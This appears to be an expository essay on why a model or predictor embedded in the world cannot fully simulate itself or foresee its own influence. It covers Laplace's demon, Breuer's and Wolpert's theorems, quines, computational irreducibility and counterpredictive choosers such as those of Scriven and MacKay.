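# Limits of simulating the future of the world: why a model cannot fully include itself or foresee its own influence

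## What it would take to simulate the future of the world

A simulation of the future starts from a description of the present and applies rules of change, step by step, until it reaches a later date. Weather services run such simulations every day for the atmosphere, and finance ministries run them for national economies. Simulating the future of the whole world would mean doing the same for everything at once. The simulation would then have to include the computer it runs on, the people who operate it and the people who read its results. Philosophers, physicists, computer scientists and economists have all worked on the problems this creates.

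A *model* represents some part of the world with a set of quantities that describe its condition and rules for how they change. Running the rules forward in time is a *simulation*. A *forecast* is a statement about the future, whether or not it is based on a simulation. It may name one outcome ("the economy will grow by 2 percent"), or it may be a *probability forecast*, which spreads chances over several outcomes ("a 30 percent chance of recession"). An *algorithm* is a finite list of instructions exact enough for a machine to carry out without judgement, and every computer simulation follows one. *Self-reference* occurs when a statement, program or model is among the things it is about. It is harmless in "This sentence has five words", which is true, but nobody can consistently call "This sentence is false" either true or false.

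### Laplace's intellect

In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, English translation 1902), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of every thing at one instant, and can analyse all of it. For such an intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", and it would know the future as well as the past. Later writers called it Laplace's demon.

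Laplace had in mind the prediction of a comet's return, which he counted as verified. Edmond Halley had recognised the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 as a single object and predicted that it would return in late 1758 or early 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how much Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path, and predicted that it would pass closest to the sun around the beginning of April 1759. Laplace thought that a molecule of air follows a path just as certain as a planet's, and that only our ignorance makes it look different.

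Within a few lines of describing this intelligence, Laplace writes that the human mind will always remain "infinitely removed" from it, and his essay is about probability, the tool people need because they are so far from it. It is therefore unfair to read the passage, as people often do, as a boast about what science will one day do. *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026) makes the same objection, and divides the intelligence's advantage into laws, data and computing power. In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) give the demon much the same three powers: it knows the true rules of change, knows the true starting state, and can calculate any later state as fast as it likes.

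Neither list includes an output. Laplace's intelligence doesn't need one because it has no audience, but a forecaster who lives in the world does, because a forecast doesn't exist until it is written, spoken or stored as a number. To simulate the future, such a forecaster therefore needs a state, laws, computing time and an output.

### Fixed and foreseeable

Determinism is the thesis that the way things are at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. Predictability means that a particular person or machine can work out what will happen before it happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* explains that neither implies the other. Parts of a world without determinism may be highly predictable. On the usual understanding of quantum physics, nothing fixes when a given radium atom will decay, yet physicists know very accurately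 how long half of a large lump will take. And in a fully determined world, no intelligence inside it could have the computing power to predict the actual future, at least if that world were anything like ours.

A common compromise, which *Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory* (2025) adopts, is that determinism guarantees predictability in principle but not in practice. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, think even this claims too much, because the guarantee holds only for an external predictor, which stands outside the universe and observes it without affecting it. Given the starting state and the laws, an external predictor can always derive what comes later. An embedded predictor is a physical part of the universe (a person, a computer, an institution), so its prediction has causes and effects like any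 other physical event. In a deterministic world, the starting state settles both what the embedded predictor will print and what will happen, but determinism alone does not guarantee that the two agree, and neither does a bigger computer.

Clairaut's prediction could succeed because embedded prediction works when the predictor's influence on its target is small enough to leave out. Rummens and Cuypers give the example of Jupiter's orbit. An astronomer's calculations are physical activity, so they exert a gravitational pull on the planet, but one so small that the astronomer can ignore it. The predictor is never completely separate from the target, and the degree of separation depends on the target.

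### A forecasting office and its four difficulties

Suppose a national forecasting office, similar to those in many countries, simulates the coming year's economy each December. Its economists load the latest figures on output, prices, jobs and debt into a computer, run the simulation and publish the result, such as growth of 2 percent and unemployment at 5 percent. Now suppose the office tries to simulate everything that could affect next year's economy.

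If x is the state of the world today and U is the rule that carries the world forward by one day, the state a year from now is U applied 365 times to x. An external predictor keeps x and U outside the world, but the office has to store its description of x in its own computer's memory, which is part of x. Its version of U has to cover the behaviour of its own staff and machines. Computing the forecast uses up part of the period being forecast, and the output goes to the people whose conduct the office is trying to foresee. The description, the rule, the computing time and the output each cause a separate problem when they are part of the world being predicted.

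**The model must include a description of the office.** The office employs a few hundred people in a country of millions, so leaving out their wages and electricity use is harmless. But the December figure reaches the central bank, and the model needs that figure to forecast what the bank will do. The figure is also what the economists are running the model to find. A complete model, meaning one that represents every fact about the world including the model and the process that runs it, would also have to describe the computer's own memory, including the part that holds the description. This difficulty concerns space and structure, and it arises even if nobody sees the forecast.

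**The simulation must finish before the year does.** Suppose that the computer needs 25 hours to simulate one day. If it starts on 1 January, simulating the year takes a little over 380 days, and the result for 31 December appears in the middle of the following January. The result for every other day also arrives after that day has ended. An external predictor could take a million years, because its time is separate from ours. The office can go faster by leaving things out, as real forecasters do, but then its model is no longer complete.

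**Someone may read the forecast and do the opposite.** The owner of a large carmaker resents the office and has resolved to open the new plant if the office forecasts that it will stay shut, and to keep it shut if the office forecasts that it will open. Whatever the office publishes about the plant will be wrong. The owner doesn't need free will for this, since, as Rummens and Cuypers note, a computer that outputs 1 when it receives 0, and 0 when it receives 1, would have the same effect. The physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert has proved a much more general result about predictors inside a universe, which Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All* describes for lay readers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told the magazine that the basic limit had "always seemed pretty obvious" and doubted that Laplace would have disagreed.

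**Publishing a forecast changes the economy.** Unlike the carmaker's owner, banks, firms and households aren't trying to prove the office wrong, but their responses can still make its forecast wrong. If the office forecasts 2 percent growth, banks might lend more freely and firms hire a little earlier, so that growth comes out at 2.4 percent. If it forecasts a recession, households might save instead of spending, which makes the recession deeper than forecast. No forecast the office publishes about the owner's plant can be correct, but it may be able to publish a correct one for the economy. If it knows how banks and households respond, it can look for a figure that will still be right after they have responded.

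If the office keeps its forecast to itself, it avoids most of the problems caused by readers, though a sufficiently well-informed opponent could calculate the forecast independently. The office still has to fit itself into the model and finish on time. An unshared forecast is also of little use to a government that wants to know what is coming.

### Limits that an outsider would share

Most explanations of why the future is hard to predict concern problems such as measurement error, chaos and quantum chance. These would hamper a predictor outside the world as much as one inside it, if both used the same data. They are therefore separate from the difficulty a model has in including itself and foreseeing its own influence.

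Measurement error is the most obvious obstacle. A forecasting office starts from estimates of last quarter's output, which are somewhat wrong. In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2024) caution social scientists that an outcome is unpredictable only relative to a given body of information. A life course that looks random in today's survey data might not look random with better data.

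Being inside the world makes its present state harder to measure, in ways that matter more to physics than to economics. *Actual Physics, Observation, and Quantum Theory* (2025) gives the example of a burst of radiation that will reach Earth in two days. Nothing travels faster than light, so nobody here can know about the burst in time to predict it. In *The View from Within*, Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026) studied observers made of the same classical particles as the things they observe, in a fully deterministic toy world. One such observer can read its record from its own complete physical state, but has only partial information about the initial state of its measuring system. It can learn at most half of the variables of the object it measures. In general, these observers were worse at predicting the future than at working out the past.

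Chaos is the rapid growth of small errors. Frigg and colleagues illustrate it with a pond of fast-breeding fish. If r is the fish population as a fraction of the most the pond can hold, the next week's r is 4r(1 − r). If one pond starts at 0.400 and another at 0.401, after nine weeks the first is at about 0.92 and the second at about 0.47. Laplace's intelligence could still predict the population because it knows the starting value exactly. Anyone else can instead make a probability forecast by running the rule from many plausible starting values and reporting how the results spread.

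That remedy works only with the right rule. Frigg and colleagues ran 1,024 starting values through the fish rule and through a slightly different "true" rule that differed from it by at most about 0.005 in any one week. After eight weeks the two spreads of outcomes hardly overlapped. The forecaster with the wrong rule gave high probabilities to things that did not happen and very low probabilities to things that did. This kind of model error is arguably worse than chaos, and it would also affect an outsider with a faulty rule.

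The limits of weather forecasting have little to do with the forecaster being part of the world. Meteorologists have long put the limit of detailed forecasts at about two weeks. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used the known weather of 2020 to search backwards for the starting conditions from which the AI model GraphCast would best reproduce it. With longer searches on a subset of dates, the forecasts stayed skilful for 27.5 days. This method can't be used for real forecasts, because it requires knowing the later weather, but the result suggests that much of the two-week limit comes from the starting data. A model can also forecast the large features of a system better when it leaves out some of the small ones. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) compared versions of another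 AI model, Pangu-Weather. The version that advances a day at a time stayed skilful for 9.3 days, while the one that advances an hour at a time stayed skilful for only 2.0. The researchers trace the difference to training data that leave out fast, small-scale motion, whose errors grow quickest.

Quantum chance raises a different problem. On the standard view, no fact about a radium atom determines when it will decay, so nobody can do better than a probability forecast, whatever data they have and wherever they are. Physicists and philosophers still dispute that view, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes deterministic versions of quantum mechanics. Whoever is right, the answer affects the forecasting office and an outsider with the same information equally.

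The theory of computation sets another limit. Cris Moore designed an imaginary pinball machine whose ball carries out a computation as it bounces. Even with exact knowledge of the machine, no algorithm can determine, for every arrangement of the bumpers, whether the ball will ever come out. Quanta Magazine's *'Next-Level' Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) reports this and several later examples, but notes that the result strictly requires something infinite, such as a ball placed with infinite precision. An external predictor that uses an algorithm would face the same limit.

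### Weather, elections and markets

In *Why are some things easier to forecast than others?* (carried by R-bloggers), the statistician Rob Hyndman writes that a quantity is easier to forecast when we understand its causes well, we have plenty of data, and the forecast cannot affect the outcome. Electricity demand usually meets all three conditions, while exchange rates meet only the one about data.

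Weather is hard to predict because it is chaotic and instruments measure it imperfectly, but a ten-day forecast has almost no effect on the weather it predicts. People who hear that rain is coming carry umbrellas or stack sandbags, which changes how wet they get and how much damage a flood does, but not how much rain falls. Over decades, climate projections can affect the climate, because governments partly base emissions policy on them.

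In an election, voters read the forecasts about them. A poll that shows one candidate far ahead may keep that candidate's supporters at home or draw undecided voters to the likely winner, and the pollster has to guess which. Markets react faster, and with money at stake. If a trusted office announced on Monday that the currency would lose 5 percent by Friday, holders would sell before Friday.

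## Whether a complete model can fit inside the world it models

Suppose the forecasting office keeps its forecasts secret, so that nobody reacts to them. For a complete model, its computers would still need room for a description of the whole country, including the computers themselves. A computer program can contain its own full text, and under certain assumptions a computer can work out the full state of a world that includes it, even though it seems obvious that a part cannot hold the whole. The impossibility proofs are also correct, so they and these constructions must concern different things.

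### The size argument and Royce's map

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two imaginary characters. Alexei plays a video game. He can hold the whole game in his mind, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in it. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to influence, so she is smaller than it. She can't model that environment in every detail, because her model would have to include a model of herself as big as she is, which wouldn't fit inside her head.

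The argument assumes that a detailed model must be as large as the thing it represents. That is true of a full-size copy, but a map is much smaller than its territory, so a very good map might be able to include itself. In *The World and the Individual* (1899), the American philosopher Josiah Royce imagined a perfect map of England drawn on a piece of English ground. Because the map is part of England, it has to show a smaller map of itself, which has to show a still smaller one, and so on without end.

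Royce thought the map was possible despite the regress, which he used to illustrate how something could be truly infinite. He was right about a map on a mathematical plane, because even a tiny patch of the plane contains as many points as a whole country. All the nested maps fit, and they shrink towards a single point, the only point on the map that lies exactly on the spot it represents.

But the ground in England is made of atoms, which limits how small a map can be. At a scale of 1 to 100,000, a map of an area 500 kilometres across is 5 metres wide. The map on that map is 0.05 millimetres wide, and the next is half a nanometre wide, the width of a few atoms. The one after that would be far smaller than an atom, so nobody could draw it. Royce's regress therefore shows that a map drawn in this way needs infinitely fine detail. It doesn't cover other kinds of model with finite detail, but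 a counting argument can settle what happens to them.

### Counting the states

A memory of 3 bits, each either 0 or 1, has 8 possible states, from 000 to 111. Suppose the whole world consists of this memory and a lamp that is either on or off. The world then has 16 possible states, two for each state of the memory. If the memory reads 101, for example, the lamp could be on or off, and nobody who consults only the memory can tell which.

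The same holds for any finite sizes. If the memory has m states, the rest of the world has r states, and the two can vary independently, the world has m × r states. That is more than m whenever r is at least 2, so the memory has too few states to represent each state of the world differently.

The counting argument rules out a memory that is right whatever the rest of the world is like, but a memory can still be right in some worlds. Suppose the entry 101 means "the memory reads 101 and the lamp is off", and the other seven entries work the same way. Whenever the lamp is off, the memory then holds a complete and true description of a world that contains the memory, without any regress. The description is true in 8 of the 16 possible worlds and false in the rest, where the lamp is on.

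It also depends on the lamp being independent of the memory. If someone wires the lamp to be on exactly when the memory's first bit is 1, only 8 worlds are possible, and the memory has a different state for each. In principle, a strict enough law connecting the memory to everything else would remove the difficulty, but no such law connects the forecasting office's disks to the contents of every household's refrigerator.

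### Breuer's theorem

If positions and speeds can take any value, the world has infinitely many states, and a part of it can have as many states as the whole. Counting states therefore can't show whether a complete model would fit inside the world. But Breuer (1995) proved in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* that, even in these cases, no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The theorem holds in both classical and quantum physics, whether or not the system's changes involve chance.

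Write s for a state of the whole system and R(s) for the state the observer is in when the system is in s. The proof needs three assumptions:

1. The observer's information about the system is in the observer's own state. Each reading the observer can end up with is compatible with some set of system states.
2. At least two different system states, s and s′, leave the observer in the same state, so that R(s) = R(s′).
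3. Readings are consistent. If a reading is compatible with a system state, the observer really has that reading in that state. A dial that points to 5 cannot truthfully mean "the dial points to 7".

Now suppose the observer could identify every state of the system exactly. Then some reading a would be compatible only with s, and some reading b only with s′. By the third assumption, the observer is in state a when the system is in s, so a = R(s). Likewise, b = R(s′). But R(s) = R(s′), so a and b are the same reading. The same reading cannot be compatible only with s and also only with s′, so the observer cannot identify every state exactly.

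In the world with the lamp, s and s′ could be the two states in which the memory reads 101. *Information Systems Self-description and Quantum Measurement Problem* (Mayburov, 2004) explains that such pairs should exist in general because the observer has fewer degrees of freedom (independent ways of varying) than the system that contains it. Two quantum systems can have correlations that belong to the pair and not to either one alone. Breuer's theorem also implies that an observer cannot measure such correlations between itself and something else. Mayburov describes a quantity of this kind that a third party could measure from outside, but the observer inside the pair could not.

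Under the theorem, an observer inside a system cannot identify every present state of that system. The observer may still identify some of them, as the memory does when the lamp is off, and the theorem does not rule out a full account of an earlier state. It does not apply to an observer outside the system. It also does not establish how much an observer inside must miss, which might be one lamp or most of the economy.

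*Undecidable classical properties of observers*, by Aerts, reaches a similar conclusion by an argument closer to the liar sentence, "This sentence is false". Aerts calls an observation perfect if the observer's yes-or-no answer is right whatever state the observed thing is in, and asks whether observers can establish by their own observation that they observe some property of themselves perfectly. The proof requires that for every state in which an observer can answer a question, there is another state that gives the opposite answer. In one of these reversed states, the observer answers "no, this observation is not perfect". If that answer is right, the observation was perfect after all, and the answer should have been yes. A second observer could check the first, but would have the same trouble checking itself. Breuer's proof is more secure because it doesn't need the reversed states, but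 Aerts adds that observers may often be right about themselves without being able to confirm it.

Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) proved in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* that adding a higher-level component to observe, represent or control a system cannot produce a complete representation of the whole system. The new component is also part of the system, so it must be represented too. Their result covers physical systems in general, with living things and robots in mind, and they conclude that a system's model of itself can at best be a useful approximation. For the same reason, an organisation cannot get round these limits by adding a department that watches the rest.

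### Short laws for large worlds

A complete model of a world can be a short set of rules and a starting state, rather than a list of every fact. In the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970, the world is a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step. These rules apply to a grid of any size, and some patterns on the grid work as general-purpose computers. If the starting pattern also has a short description, a few lines of text determine everything that will ever happen in that world. A computer on the grid could easily store those lines, even though they also determine the computer's own history.

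Demski and Garrabrant accept this exception to the size argument. They note that an agent smaller than its world might know the true physics and starting conditions but be able to work out their consequences only very roughly. Its model would be complete in the sense that every fact follows from it, but to learn what the world is like today, the agent would have to run the rules forward from the beginning.

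Not every world has a short description. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The first million digits of pi have low complexity, because a short program can calculate them. For a string x without any pattern, the shortest program may be "print x", which is about as long as x. Szangolies (2018) points out in *Epistemic Horizons and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* that some program will always reproduce the observations made of a system, because they are finite, but that such a "law" may be as long as the observations and predict nothing further.

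Most strings are also patternless. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs that are more than ten bits shorter, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. By the same counting argument, a memory with room only for short descriptions can describe only a few worlds, because there are few short descriptions.

Szangolies also gives an intermediate example, a process that outputs the square of each whole number, except at multiples of three, where it outputs a random bit. An observer can replace two thirds of the output with a short rule but has to store the rest. Any description of a country would similarly combine short rules with details that have to be stored. Tax law is short compared with the tax returns it governs, but nobody can derive a particular household's savings from the law.

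### A program that contains its own text

Royce's regress returns when someone tries to write a program that prints itself in the obvious way, with an instruction to print the program's own text, given in quotation marks. The quotation is part of the program, so it has to contain a copy of itself, which has to contain another copy, and so on without end.

The way out is to use one piece of text twice, once as instructions and once as material for the instructions to work on. It can be done in English:

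> Print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction writes the quoted text twice, first without quotation marks and then with them, which reproduces the whole passage above. The passage is finite because the quotation contains only the instruction, not the quotation itself.

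Programmers call a program that does this a *quine*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. This one is in the programming language Python:

```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

It works in four steps:

1. The first half of the line stores a piece of text under the name s. The stored text is a template for the program, with the mark %r in place of the part that would otherwise never end.
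2. The command at the end of the line, print(s % s), fills the gap in s with s itself.
3. The mark %r puts quotation marks around whatever fills the gap, so the stored text appears in the output just as it does in the program.
4. The doubled sign %% comes out as a single %, which makes the end of the output match the end of the program.

The output is the program, character for character. A program that can rebuild its own text can also count the letters in it, send a copy to another machine or calculate what a computer running that text would do.

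### Kleene's second recursion theorem

The logician Stephen Kleene proved that anyone writing a program can assume it has access to its own full text. Let Q(x, p) be any computable task that takes an input x and the text of a program p. Kleene's second recursion theorem states that there is a program e that outputs the result of Q(x, e) for every x where that result exists.

Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, sets out a short proof, which uses the same device as the quine. For any program t that takes two inputs, let S(t) be the text of a new program that takes one input, x, and runs t on the pair (t, x). Producing S(t) is only a matter of joining pieces of text, so a computer can do it. Now write a program k that takes two inputs, t and x, and calculates Q(x, S(t)). Finally, let e be S(k). Then:

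- Running e on x means running k on the pair (k, x), by the definition of S.
- Running k on the pair (k, x) gives Q(x, S(k)), by the definition of k.
- S(k) is e, so the result is Q(x, e).

S serves as the template here, and giving k its own text fills the gap. The proof is constructive, so it gives a recipe for writing e. Wolpert notes that the theorem also explains why computer viruses are possible and underlies John von Neumann's design for a machine that builds a copy of itself.

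### Wolpert's self-simulation lemma

A program with access to its own text still has to account for the world around the computer. Wolpert models a universe as two parts, a computer and its environment. A deterministic rule updates both together in discrete steps. The environment has a finite number of states, and the computer's memory is finite at any moment but can always grow. The function g(T, w, n) gives the state of the whole universe at step T if the environment starts in state w and the computer starts with program n.

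The lemma depends on two assumptions about the universe. Wolpert's version of the *physical Church–Turing thesis* is that a program can calculate g, so an ordinary computer with enough time and memory could compute everything the universe does. The *reverse* thesis is that the universe contains a computer that can run any program. Wolpert needs a slightly stronger form, in which the computer starts with only the program and reads in the state of the environment afterwards.

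Given both assumptions, Wolpert proves that for every step T there is a program n* with which the computer will eventually stop with the full state of the universe at step T in its memory, whatever state the environment starts in. That state includes what the computer was doing at step T. The proof applies Kleene's theorem to the task of calculating g(T, w, n), with w as the input and n as the program text. By the theorem, there is a program n* that, given w, outputs g(T, w, n*), the state at step T of the universe in which the computer started with n*. By the reverse thesis, the computer can run n*.

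Wolpert describes a laptop with expandable memory. Its owner loads the self-simulating program, enters the state of everything outside the laptop (including the owner), isolates the laptop from its surroundings and lets it run. When it stops, its memory holds the state of the owner, the laptop and everything else at step T.

The computer always finishes after step T. Suppose it finished at step T or earlier. Its memory doesn't change once it has finished, so at step T the memory would contain the full state of the universe at step T, which consists of the environment's state and the memory's own contents. The memory would then be longer than itself, which is impossible for any finite memory as long as the environment has more than one possible state. The laptop doesn't need infinite detail, as Royce's map does, because it only has to show an earlier state of itself rather than its current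 one.

A computer can easily meet Wolpert's definition by staying blank until step T and then copying down the state of its surroundings, which is observation, not simulation. Wolpert excludes this by requiring the computer to be cut off from its environment after an early step. But even a computer that is cut off can read in the environment's starting state, do nothing but count up to T, record its own simple state at that moment, and only then start calculating the environment's state at step T. Wolpert regards this as a milder form of cheating. The example shows why there is no infinite regress, since the computer can find out what state it was in without running a copy of itself.

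### Why the lemma and the counting argument agree

Suppose a computer has 3 bits of memory and its environment is a single lamp, which is either on or off. The world then has 4 bits. To record all 4, the computer must add at least one bit of memory, but adding one bit brings the world to 5. The memory can then hold the world's earlier 4-bit state but not its present 5-bit state. However much memory the computer adds, the world is always larger than its memory, as the counting argument and Breuer's theorem require.

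Over unlimited time, memory can grow without limit, so counting states no longer shows whether a complete model can fit inside its world. An infinite collection can match a part of itself one to one, as the whole numbers match the even numbers. In the same way, the possible contents of an ever-growing memory can match the possible states of a world that includes the memory.

The lemma also requires the computer to distinguish fewer worlds than the counting argument does. The counting argument concerns a memory that has to be right for every possible combination of its own contents and everything else. In the lemma, the program n* is fixed in advance and the rule is deterministic, so the only unknown is the environment's initial state. The computer reads this in, and for the lamp it may be a single bit.

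Wolpert's lemma shows that the computers in a series of nested simulations are copies of one another and can all calculate the same things, but each simulated computer lags behind the one that runs it. This refutes the argument some people have made that each simulation must be computationally weaker than the one that runs it, until the innermost computers can't simulate anything.

Wolpert does not claim that our universe meets the assumptions. Its laws might not be fully computable, and cosmology might rule out memory that can grow forever, in which case the lemma would hold at most for as long as the memory lasted. On the other hand, a universe needs only a computer that can run the particular program n*, not one that can run every program. Wolpert also asks whether quantum physics, which forbids copying an unknown quantum state exactly, would prevent self-simulation at that level of detail.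 For the forecasting office, the delay matters more than any of this, because even with perfect data and endless memory, it would get a complete account of next December only after next December.

### The simulation that falls behind

Suppose simulating one second of the world takes two seconds, and the simulation starts at time zero. After ten seconds, the computer's screen shows the world at second 5. The simulated computer has been running for five seconds, so its own screen shows second 2.5. The screen inside that one shows second 1.25. If the computer takes one step every nanosecond, the nesting stops at the thirty-fifth screen, which belongs to a computer that has not yet completed its first step.

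If the computer could simulate a second in half a second, then after ten seconds its screen would show the world at second twenty. That image would include the computer's own screen, which would be showing second forty, including a screen showing second eighty, and so on. A finite screen would need to display an endless future. Wolpert's proof of the delay excludes this case. *Physical unknowables* quotes a similar result, that no universe can contain a computer that processes information as fast as the universe does.

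Weather services can forecast the weather before it happens because their models leave out almost everything in the world, including the weather services themselves. A simulation can also get ahead by using a shortcut instead of working through every step. For example, a clock's hour hand that points to 3 now will point to 7 in 1,000 hours, because dividing 1,000 by 12 leaves a remainder of 4. A machine can use the same shortcut on itself, so a clock with a small calculator inside could correctly display its own reading for any future hour.

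Szangolies credits the philosopher Karl Popper with one of the earliest arguments, from 1950, that no physical system can perfectly predict its own behaviour. Without the word "perfectly", the clock would contradict this claim, because it predicts one fact about itself, though not the full state of its world. It can predict that fact because the fact follows a simple pattern and the prediction does not disturb it.

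### Processes without shortcuts

In the opposite case, nobody can find the outcome of a process much faster than by going through all its steps. The physicist Stephen Wolfram named this *computational irreducibility*. One of his examples, Rule 30, acts on a row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At each step, a cell copies its left neighbour's value if the cell and its right neighbour are both 0. Otherwise it takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value. If the row starts with a single 1, the successive values of the middle cell look random.

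A process can look random and still have a shortcut. The digits of pi look random, but mathematicians can calculate distant binary digits without calculating the ones before them. To show that a process is irreducible, we would have to prove that no possible program can find its result much faster than running it step by step.

Such a proof exists for some problems. The *time hierarchy theorem*, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965, states roughly that computers can solve more problems when they have substantially more time. For example, a program can answer some yes-or-no questions in about n³ steps for an input of length n, but no program can answer them in n² steps for every input.

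The proof uses a program D that takes the text of any program p, of length n, and runs p on that text for up to n³ steps. If p gives an answer in that time, D gives the opposite answer. Otherwise, D answers no. Suppose a program q always gave the same answers as D within n² steps. Running q inside D takes some extra steps, but n³ is large enough to cover them when q's text is long, and adding comments to q makes it longer without changing its answers. When D is given the text of this longer q, it can therefore finish running q and give the opposite answer. This contradicts the assumption that q always agrees with D, so no such q exists.

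The theorem directly limits prediction in any world that contains general-purpose computers. No single method can predict, for every program and every number of steps, what the program will have done by then while taking far fewer steps than the program itself. The limit applies to steps rather than seconds, so a fast computer can still get ahead of a slow one, but no computer in the world can get ahead of the fastest one this way.

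The theorem proves only that a method must fail on some cases, and those may be unusual ones. It doesn't show that any particular economy, storm or row of cells lacks a shortcut. For most real processes, people believe there is no shortcut because nobody has found one, or because they rely on an unproved assumption.

Such assumptions can fail. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions, each involving at most three true-or-false variables, can all hold at once. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time needed to solve the hardest cases grows exponentially with the number of variables. Many researchers relied on this hypothesis to argue that other problems were hard. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that an AI system at OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with a method that solves 3-SAT in less than exponential time.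 The arguments that depended on the hypothesis lost their support, but the time hierarchy theorem still holds because it depends on no unproved assumption.

### Which versions of the claim are true

"A model cannot include itself" can mean several things, and only some of them are true.

| Claim | Verdict | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| A program cannot contain its own full text. | False | A quine does. |
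| A computer cannot store laws that govern the whole world, including the computer. | False | It can if the laws are short enough. |
| A memory cannot hold a true and complete description of the present world. | False as a general rule | It may be right in some worlds, as when the lamp is off. |
| An observer cannot distinguish all present states of a world that contains the observer. | True | The rest of the world must be able to vary while the observer stays the same. |
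| A computer cannot calculate a complete past state of a world that contains the computer. | False as a general rule | It can in a computable world with memory that can keep growing. |
| A computer cannot finish a complete simulation of its world before the moment it simulates. | True in Wolpert's model | The output must be a full record of the state, and the environment must have more than one possible state. |
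| A machine cannot predict anything about its own future. | False | A clock can. |

The true claims all concern complete detail, which no working forecaster needs.

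## Predictions defeated by a device that does the opposite

A computer predicts whether a lamp will be on in one minute and shows its prediction on a screen as either ON or OFF. The lamp is wired to the screen so that it lights when the screen shows OFF and stays dark when the screen shows ON. Either prediction will therefore be wrong, so better data, a faster processor and unlimited time would not help.

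The lamp is a *contrarian device*, meaning a person or machine that learns of a prediction about its behaviour and does something else. Philosophers usually call this a counterpredictive device. The carmaker's owner who resented the forecasting office was another. The lamp is simple enough to model and fast enough to simulate, and anyone in the room can predict what it will do by looking at the screen.

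In one sense the computer can also predict what the lamp will do. Rummens and Cuypers imagine a predictor that gives a default answer whenever it cannot find a correct one. If the default is OFF, the computer can work out that the screen will show OFF and that the lamp will therefore light. It then has the right answer stored in its memory, but showing that answer would make it wrong. The wiring rules out a correct prediction that reaches the lamp in time. Philosophers have argued since 1950 about whether cases like this reveal a deeper limit.

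### Popper, MacKay and Scriven

Popper argued in 1950 that a calculating machine cannot predict itself perfectly, even in a world that obeys classical physics. Rummens and Cuypers find three arguments in his paper. Two concern the machine's difficulty in describing its own act of describing and in holding enough information about itself, problems of the kind that Breuer later made exact. The third uses Kurt Gödel's proof that a consistent system of mathematics rich enough to include arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Popper considers a machine that must predict whether it will later be able to settle whether the information it then holds is consistent. He argues that because the machine can't settle the question of consistency, it can't make the prediction either.

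The reply to this third argument is that someone could build a machine that answers every such mathematical question with an error message, which would be easy to predict. Popper seems to have accepted that the arguments were not fully convincing. He returned to self-prediction in *The Open Universe* (1982), where he also argued that nobody can foresee the growth of knowledge.

In 1960, Donald MacKay, a British brain researcher, considered what a person can believe rather than what a machine can calculate. Suppose a scientist examines a diner's brain and calculates that the diner will order tea. The calculation starts from the brain's current state, which includes no belief about the prediction. Believing the prediction would change that state, so the calculation would no longer apply. The diner might therefore be wrong to believe a prediction that is true as long as the diner doesn't believe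 it. The scientist could allow for the effect of belief and look for a prediction that would be true if the diner believed it. But the diner might not be wrong to reject that prediction, because its truth would depend on the diner believing it.

MacKay concluded that statements about a person's future choices are neither true nor false until the person chooses. Rummens and Cuypers object that this makes the truth of a prediction depend on whether the event would stay the same if its causes changed, and hardly any event would. Their objection does not affect MacKay's observation that a scientist can correctly predict a diner's choice even though the diner would be wrong to believe the prediction.

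The argument that started most of the later debate came from the philosopher Michael Scriven. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, described a chooser and a predictor under three conditions:

1. The chooser picks rationally among two or more options and is able to take any of them.
2. The chooser wants above all not to be predicted. In Scriven's terms, the value of surprising the predictor is greater than the largest difference in value between the options.
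3. The chooser knows what data the predictor has, and can work out everything that follows from those data before the choice is due.

Suppose the data correctly imply that the chooser will take option A. The chooser has the same data, reaches the same conclusion and takes option B instead, so the prediction is false, which contradicts the assumption. Scriven concludes that the data imply either a false prediction or no prediction.

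In this version, nobody announces a prediction. Psychologists already knew that telling people what they will do may change what they do, and they could avoid the problem by keeping their predictions secret. Scriven thought this version was worse because the predictor cannot make a prediction at all: "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not."

Scriven's argument may assume what it sets out to prove, because it supposes that the chooser can always do the opposite of what is predicted. Scriven might find it impossible to disobey a predictor who knew everything about him. He proposed an experiment to settle this. A predictor who knows little about him guesses whether he will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and Scriven turns the other way. A single round proves little, because there is one chance in two that an all-knowing psychologist would have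 announced a different direction from the guesser. After ten rounds, the chance that the guesser never made the same announcement as the psychologist would have made is below one in a thousand. Scriven has therefore very likely defied at least one prediction that perfect knowledge would have produced.

A third person who watches both of them can often predict the outcome, as the visitor who looks at the screen can predict the lamp. Scriven accepts this unless the chooser also wants to defeat the third person and knows what that person knows. Even then, a chooser with n options can be sure of defeating at most n − 1 predictors, since n predictors could each name a different option. A vague prediction can also be safe. Someone choosing among a hundred hotels can defeat the prediction "the Grand" by staying elsewhere, but a forecast that the person will stay somewhere other than the Grand would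 then be correct, though not very useful.

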